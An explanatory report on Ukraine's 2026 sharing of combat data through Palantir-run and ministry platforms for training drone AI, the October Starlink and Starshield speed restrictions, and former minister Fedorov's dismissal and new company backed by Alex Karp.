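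Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development* (2026) reported that Fedorov presented the exchange as a win for both sides, in which partners get real combat data and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner. The Insider dates a similar "win-win" statement to his meeting with Karp in May, but the statement fits the March policy better because it refers to partners training their models on the data, whereas the Dataroom was for Ukrainian companies.

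Ukraine also has a diplomatic motive. LexisNexis' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* describes Ukraine as trying to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of the war. That same week, Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern states that had asked for help against Iranian Shaheds.

There is a market for such data. In June 2026, the firm Enabled Intelligence was preparing to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

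Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs on 24 August, when Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement in Kyiv. In return for access, Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Three British start-ups have pilot projects under the deal. One combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The sensors will first protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", and the British government suggests that airports and prisons could use them later.

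Ukraine may get useful technology from the agreement, but Britain's benefits are easier to identify. The British announcement names a product and a first site for it in Britain, while it mostly offers Ukraine expertise. Three days after the signing, a defence source confirmed that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

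### Who owns the data and the models

Valerii Markus, a serviceman and popular blogger, asked in May 2026 what Ukraine was getting from Palantir in return for its data. In a Facebook post quoted in dev.ua's *I see a disturbing picture*, he called the data a strategic asset that Ukraine could exchange for technology, investment or security guarantees. He feared that the country was giving it up in exchange for free use of a program, without a public contract or a clear statement of who held the rights. Ukrainians, he wrote, were "paying with blood" for data that others could turn into money and influence. He added that he might be wrong because he did not have all the information.

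Markus's complaint is partly addressed by the public record. The companies known to train models in the Dataroom are Ukrainian, so Ukraine's industry benefits directly, and Palantir's documented role is to provide the software. In September, after news that Karp would invest in Fedorov's company, Tetiana Nikolaienko, deputy head of the defence ministry's public anti-corruption council, went further than Markus and said that the ministry under Fedorov "gives" military data to Palantir, according to ZN.UA's *Військові дані в обмін на інвестиції?*. Official accounts describe data held in an environment that runs on Palantir's software, which does not mean that the company receives a copy. But they do not rule out that Palantir's staff can see the data.

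Palantir has addressed concerns about access to its clients' data in general terms. In late 2025 it emerged that the Swiss armed forces had dropped its software after an internal audit found that data might leak to the American government and its intelligence services. Palantir told Lunden that there was "no truth to it whatsoever" and that contracts, procedures and technical controls give customers full control of their data. In 2020 it had written that it could not reuse clients' data for its own purposes. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes that this policy does not describe the Dataroom agreement. The government has not said in its announcements who owns the datasets, what Palantir may see or keep, or what either side pays.

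Karp's statement in May that Palantir has no access to the data in Ukrainian air-defence and targeting work is more specific, but it is still the company's own claim. Palantir has also said that its targeting models improve with each strike. Both statements could be true if the improved models stay in Ukraine's installation. The contract, or an independent audit of who can log in and what they can copy, would show whether Palantir has access to the data.

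Palantir gains experience of what developers need in wartime, even if it copies no images, and few of its rivals have a comparable customer. Louis Mosley, who runs its business in Britain and Europe, said at Davos in January that no other country had "that data asset".

The ministry calls the models trained in the Dataroom the companies' "own", which suggests that the developers keep them. Its Dataroom announcements do not say whether the state has any rights over the models or whether developers may sell them abroad. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* says that the Dataroom may later become a channel for sharing battle-tested algorithms with allies. If so, someone will have to decide which algorithms to share and who gets paid.

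Avengers Labs has clearer rules. Companies sign licences with the ministry, and Cabinet Resolution No. 310 of March 2026 sets out the terms of participation. Applicants must not be under sanctions, and they must have no businesses in Russia, no presence in occupied territory, and no owners or managers with Russian ties.

### Interception without human intervention

On launch day, the Ministry of Digital Transformation said the Dataroom would speed up work on systems that detect and intercept Russian assets "without human intervention", as Hubina reported in *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*. Fedorov wrote that interceptors worked well, but that defending against thousands of targets requires machines that can identify and counter them on their own.

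The argument is strongest for Shaheds, which have no crew. But a model could misclassify a Ukrainian drone or a crewed aircraft as a Shahed, and an interception over a town can drop wreckage on people. Neither ministry said in its launch statement whether a person must approve an attack or can call it off. Karp told UNITED24 Media that people must be able to intervene, but his principle does not bind the Ukrainian army.

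Avengers Labs raises harder problems because its images include infantry. The ministry describes two common uses for models trained there. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself through the final stage. In the other, an unmanned system enters an area, finds its own target and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That phrase leaves unclear whether the system would ask a human for approval. In March, Fedorov had spoken more cautiously of systems that "support decision-making", a different goal from removing the person.

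### The programme after Fedorov

The data programme continued after Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July 2026. In August the defence ministry announced that Ukrainian companies had access to Avengers Labs and that the first had signed licences. Britain joined the same month, and Denmark had begun working with the platform by November.

At the end of November, the ministry announced that it would merge the Dataroom with Avengers Labs. It expects the combined data and tools to improve models faster. The main focus will still be recognizing aerial targets. The ministry also plans to give developers wider access and bring in more foreign partners under agreements between governments, which would loosen the original restriction to Ukrainian industry.

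Компьютерное Обозрение's report on the merger does not mention Palantir, so it is unclear whether the combined platform will run on Palantir's software or on the system that DELTA's developers built. If it runs on Palantir's, that software will hold millions of images of the ground war as well as pictures of drones, and the unpublished terms on access will matter more than they did in January.

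## Disputes over private power: the Starlink restrictions and Karp's investment in Fedorov's company

In October 2026 fast-moving Ukrainian drones lost their satellite connection, and the disruption lasted ten days. For most of that time neither SpaceX nor the White House admitted ordering it. Six weeks earlier Fedorov, who had by then left government, had announced that Palantir's chief executive would invest in his new defence company. Both events strengthened the complaint that Fedorov's partnerships left too much of Ukraine's war under private control.

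### Starlink before October 2026

Musk answered Fedorov's tweet of 26 February 2022 the same day, saying Starlink was active in Ukraine. Ukrainian troops came to rely on it for communications at the front and later for controlling drones, but Musk decided where it worked. In September 2023 he said he had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because its obvious aim was to sink the Russian fleet.

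Ukraine has sometimes benefited from SpaceX's control over who can use Starlink. Russian forces used the service without authorization until SpaceX cut them off in early February 2026, a few weeks after Fedorov became defence minister.

*Zelenskyy details rift with Ukraine's dismissed defense minister Fedorov* (Kullab, 2026) reports Zelensky's account of another of the ministry's dealings with SpaceX that year. Zelensky said the defence ministry had told him that SpaceX would let Ukraine use Starlink over Russian territory for deep strikes, subject to political approval. He took the idea to President Trump and told him that Musk had confirmed it, and the two sides discussed how to pay for it. At a later meeting, Trump told Zelensky that Musk had refused, and accused him of deception. Zelensky said Musk considered the plan a dangerous escalation. When Zelensky went back to the ministry, officials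 told him that "maybe it was so".

Zelensky gave this version five weeks after dismissing Fedorov, and he did not accuse him of lying. The ministry and SpaceX may have misunderstood each other, with the ministry thinking that only Trump's consent was missing and SpaceX thinking it had agreed to nothing.

Ukraine uses both Starlink, the commercial satellite service that SpaceX owns and runs, and Starshield, the military version that SpaceX developed for governments. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, explains that Starshield relies on Starlink's satellites. An American official can therefore decide what Starshield users may do, but SpaceX operates the network that carries their data.

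Georgy Trishkin, a spaceflight commentator, said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) that ordinary Starlink had stopped working in 2025 on drones flying faster than 160 km/h. Starshield kept working above that speed until 13 October 2026.

### Ten days in October

Kyiv and Washington were already quarrelling over Ukraine's bombing of Russian refineries. Trump blamed the attacks for high energy prices ahead of the November midterm elections, though experts attributed the prices mainly to the American-Israeli war with Iran. Trump had also made a deal for Russia to supply more than 2.25 million barrels of diesel to the United States and other buyers. On 9 October his envoys told Ukrainian officials in Miami that Washington was frustrated by the strikes. Four days later Zelensky told the American broadcaster NPR that the Trump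 administration had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless the strikes ended.

Overnight on 14 October, SpaceX set a speed limit on Starshield terminals without warning, a source in Ukraine's defence ministry said in Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны контактирует с США, SpaceX и партнерами в НАТО* (2026). The source and Serhii Beskrestnov, a military communications specialist who advises Zelensky, both put the limit at 160 km/h. But InternetUA's *Федоров заявив про відновлення роботи Starlink для дронів* (2026) reported that drones lost their connection at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the model. Cut-offs below 160 km/h would explain why officials later spoke of restoring service "up to" that speed.

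The limit affected reconnaissance, deliveries to the front, and drones used for medium-range attacks, relaying communications and interception. A propeller-driven Shahed cruises at about 180 km/h and the jet-powered version is much faster, so an interceptor that needs Starshield cannot catch either without exceeding 160 km/h and losing its link. Beskrestnov said the change had disrupted "a number of missions", but did not say how many.

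Zelensky called the restriction a "big mistake" that would cost lives, but hoped it was a technical fault. According to Трохимчук's *Зеленський назвав обмеження Starlink «великою помилкою»*, he initially attributed the decision to the company.

That evening Fedorov, who no longer held office, announced that service up to 160 km/h was coming back. He thanked Musk and called for an end to the Starshield limit, which he called "critical for Ukraine's defense". Musk replied that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided whether to restrict it. He added that Starlink was only for civilian or defensive use. Meduza's *‘Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government.’* (2026) reports the exchange but does not explain how Fedorov knew about the restoration. The defence ministry confirmed that the connection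 had improved but said the cap remained.

On 15 October, a ministry source told Ukrinform that Starshield was again "working on the move". Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes* (2026) interpreted this as a full recovery. Another person in the ministry told Reuters the same day that Starshield worked only at speeds up to 160 km/h. The second account fits later events better, since Ukraine did not report a return to normal speeds for another nine days.

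Reuters also reported that the order came from inside the White House. Two US officials and a Western official said Pentagon leaders had received a message that Starshield needed to be slowed for the Ukrainian military. They did not say who had made the decision or who was to carry it out. A senior US official responded that "no such request was ever made by the president", and the White House did not say whether someone else there had made one. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports a separate, broader denial from an anonymous White House source, who said the administration had nothing to do with the disruption.

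Trump said on 16 October that he had not ordered the restrictions and did not know who had. The Telegraph reported that Musk had approached Trump with a proposal to slow the service, and one of its four sources said Trump had agreed. On 20 October the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the Starshield slowdown himself. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that Trump and Musk were angry about the refinery strikes and that the cap had made some attack and interceptor drones "virtually useless". Trump had said that service was fully restored, but on 23 October he promised to "get it straightened out" if problems persisted.

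On 24 October, Zelensky announced that Starlink and Starshield had returned overnight to their earlier speeds. A few hours later, Musk wrote on X that the Ukrainian military had broken Starlink's terms by using it "for offensive drone strikes to kill people", and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole" the previous week. *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* (The Queenslander, 2026) reproduces his post. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) contrasts the post with the ten days in which Musk had blamed Washington.

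### Who gave the order

Musk admitted in his post only to restricting Starlink, although several news outlets reported it as a broader admission. In the same post, he repeated that the US government controls Starshield, the service whose failure Ukraine had reported on 14 October.

His explanation has other problems. Beskrestnov said that Ukraine was "physically unable" to use Starlink for medium- and long-range attack drones, which fits Trishkin's account of a limit on ordinary Starlink since 2025. Beskrestnov also said that Ukraine did not rely on Starlink for strikes inside Russia, including those on refineries. The cap also slowed interceptors, which shoot down incoming drones and so count as defensive use under Musk's own description of the terms.

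The anonymous accounts conflict less than they appear to, since Musk could have proposed the limit, someone in the White House could have approved it and told the Pentagon, and SpaceX could have put it into effect. But Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026), which summarizes the Wall Street Journal report, notes that some officials said Musk had acted alone, while another source said he had first spoken to several senior officials, including Trump. Once the uproar began, SpaceX's representatives contacted the White House to agree on a statement that the two had coordinated their actions, but a statement written afterwards would not have been good evidence that they had.

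SpaceX almost certainly applied the limit, and Musk was probably involved in the decision. It has not been proven that Trump approved it. Republican senator Thom Tillis said he would ask the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. At the end of October the Pentagon rejected a request from senators for a review, according to BFM.ru's *AP* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. A congressional aide said the reply amounted to a refusal to investigate Musk's actions.

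### Dependence on suppliers

For Ukraine, who gave the order may matter less than the fact that someone abroad could give it overnight. Bergengruen warned in TIME in 2024 that private companies, rather than governments accountable to their people, would hold much of the power created by new military technology. Steve Blank of Stanford University told her that the war in Ukraine was the first in which most critical technologies were commercial products rather than products of government-funded laboratories. After the October restrictions, Schneid (2026) asked in the same magazine whom armies could trust to keep wartime technology running, in *Ukraine’s Satellite Disruption Exposes a Central Risk of Modern Warfare*.

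Paying for the service did not prevent the problem. Poland finances most of Ukraine's Starlink system, according to n-tv's *Ex-Minister Fedorow* (2026). Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, asked Musk on X whether he was "playing politics with your products again" and reminded him that European customers were watching. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) quotes a similar complaint from an American ally: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it."

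Trishkin blamed the customer in the United States, which The Insider took to mean the Pentagon, but he still held SpaceX partly responsible. If he is right, a better contract with the company would have given Ukraine little protection, because the American government could still have ordered the limit. If Musk acted alone, an American government contract did not stop him from imposing it.

Defenders of the arrangement usually argue that Ukraine had no comparable alternative. Musk wrote that Russia had destroyed or jammed every other means of communication early in the war, and that without Starlink the front "would collapse immediately". He called this a fact, not a threat. The lack of alternatives explains why Ukraine accepted the service in 2022, but it also shows how much power the supplier now has. In August, before the restrictions, Zelensky said that Ukraine was preparing alternatives,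 including a European communications project, but he did not suggest that any of them could replace Starlink soon.

Depending on Palantir carries a different kind of risk from depending on Starlink, because Ukraine cannot run SpaceX's satellites itself but has DELTA and, by Karp's account, writes most of its own targeting code. Losing Palantir's software would probably hurt analysis and the planning of deep strikes first. How quickly depends partly on whether Ukraine could keep running its installed copy without the company's help, which neither side has disclosed.

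### Fedorov's dismissal

Zelensky announced Fedorov's removal on 15 July 2026, reportedly after Fedorov fell out with Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's top commander. Weeks of protests followed, but Fedorov was not reinstated. He later called for an election, which Zelensky said would "split Ukraine apart" during the war.

Zelensky first discussed the dispute publicly in August. He said he still thought well of Fedorov, who "himself goes, or is pushed, into the wrong things". He criticised Fedorov's part in the protests and his call for an election, but both came after the dismissal, so they cannot explain it. The Starlink misunderstanding with Trump is a more plausible explanation, because Zelensky said it was among the reasons for "some of the steps" he had taken.

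Zelensky also brought up the ministry's $27 billion budget shortfall, which came after it spent money early in the year that the government had meant for the second half. His complaint was about planning, and Kullab does not report any accusation that Fedorov took the money.

Zelensky said he had offered Fedorov four ways to stay in government and that Fedorov had rejected them all. Zelensky later dismissed Syrskyi too, and Yevhenii Khmara became defence minister.

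### Mission Defense Partners and Karp's money

On 1 September, less than seven weeks after his dismissal, Fedorov announced a defence company, Mission Defense Partners, with Karp as its first key investor. His co-founder is Pavlo Yelizarov, known for leading the Ukrainian drone unit Lasar's Group. Radio Svoboda quoted the company's aims as strengthening Ukraine and developing defence technology for a safer world, drawing on Fedorov's experience of modern war.

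News outlets have not always separated Karp's money from Palantir's. Gonzalez (2026) calls the company "Palantir-backed" in the headline, *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm*, but names Karp as the backer in the text. An investment by Palantir would give it part ownership of the company and expose its shareholders to the risk, whereas a personal investment by Karp would give Palantir no stake. Because Karp runs Palantir, however, he would still have an interest in both a supplier to Ukraine's armed forces and a company that might sell to them.

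It is also unclear whether Karp has invested yet. According to a November report, the parties had still not signed an agreement. In December, Bloomberg reported that the company was in talks to raise $1 billion, about nine times what more than 50 Ukrainian defence start-ups together raised in 2025.

### From minister to business partner

In May 2026 Fedorov, as minister, received Karp in Kyiv and listed the results of Ukraine's work with Palantir. Less than four months later he named Karp as an investor in his company. A minister who expects a supplier's chief executive to finance his next venture has a reason to treat that supplier well, even if he never acts on it. Tetiana Nikolaienko, of the defence ministry's public anti-corruption council, linked the investment to Palantir's role in handling military data, but no document has emerged showing that one was exchanged for the other.

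Article 26 of Ukraine's Law on Prevention of Corruption restricts such moves. For a year after leaving office, former officials may not work for or make business deals with a private company if they supervised it or took part in decisions about its activities during their last year in the post. During that year, they also may not represent anyone in a case against the body where they worked. The article also bars former officials from using information they learned on the job for their own benefit, except where the law allows it.

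Whether the first rule applies depends on what Fedorov decided about Palantir in his last year, and on whether a personal investment by its chief executive counts as a deal with Palantir. The rule on information may matter more, since the new company's main selling point is what its founders learned in the war. Fedorov may sell his general experience of organising drone production or air defence, but not confidential test results or procurement plans, and an outsider would find it difficult to tell which had shaped a product.

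No public evidence shows that Fedorov broke these rules. It would help to know when he and Karp first discussed the investment. If it was after 15 July, the only question would be what a former minister may do. If it was earlier, it would also matter whether he disclosed the talks and recused himself from decisions about Palantir.

Gonzalez wrote that the venture could alienate Kyiv's European backers because Ukraine's expertise was likely to go to American firms. Europeans have paid for much of Ukraine's defence since Trump cut American aid, and would see an American investor profit from what Ukraine learned. But Karp's stake would not give Palantir or any other American firm exclusive rights to that knowledge. Britain and Denmark also have access to Ukrainian combat data through Avengers Labs.

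The argument for the company is that it could use private money to turn wartime methods into products faster than a ministry $27 billion short of funds. Foreign investment could also pay for factories in Ukraine and for exports that support its economy after the war. Fedorov made this argument when he began courting investors in 2022. Ukraine's gains will depend on where the company builds, pays tax and registers its patents, and on whether Ukrainian units can buy its products before foreign customers do.
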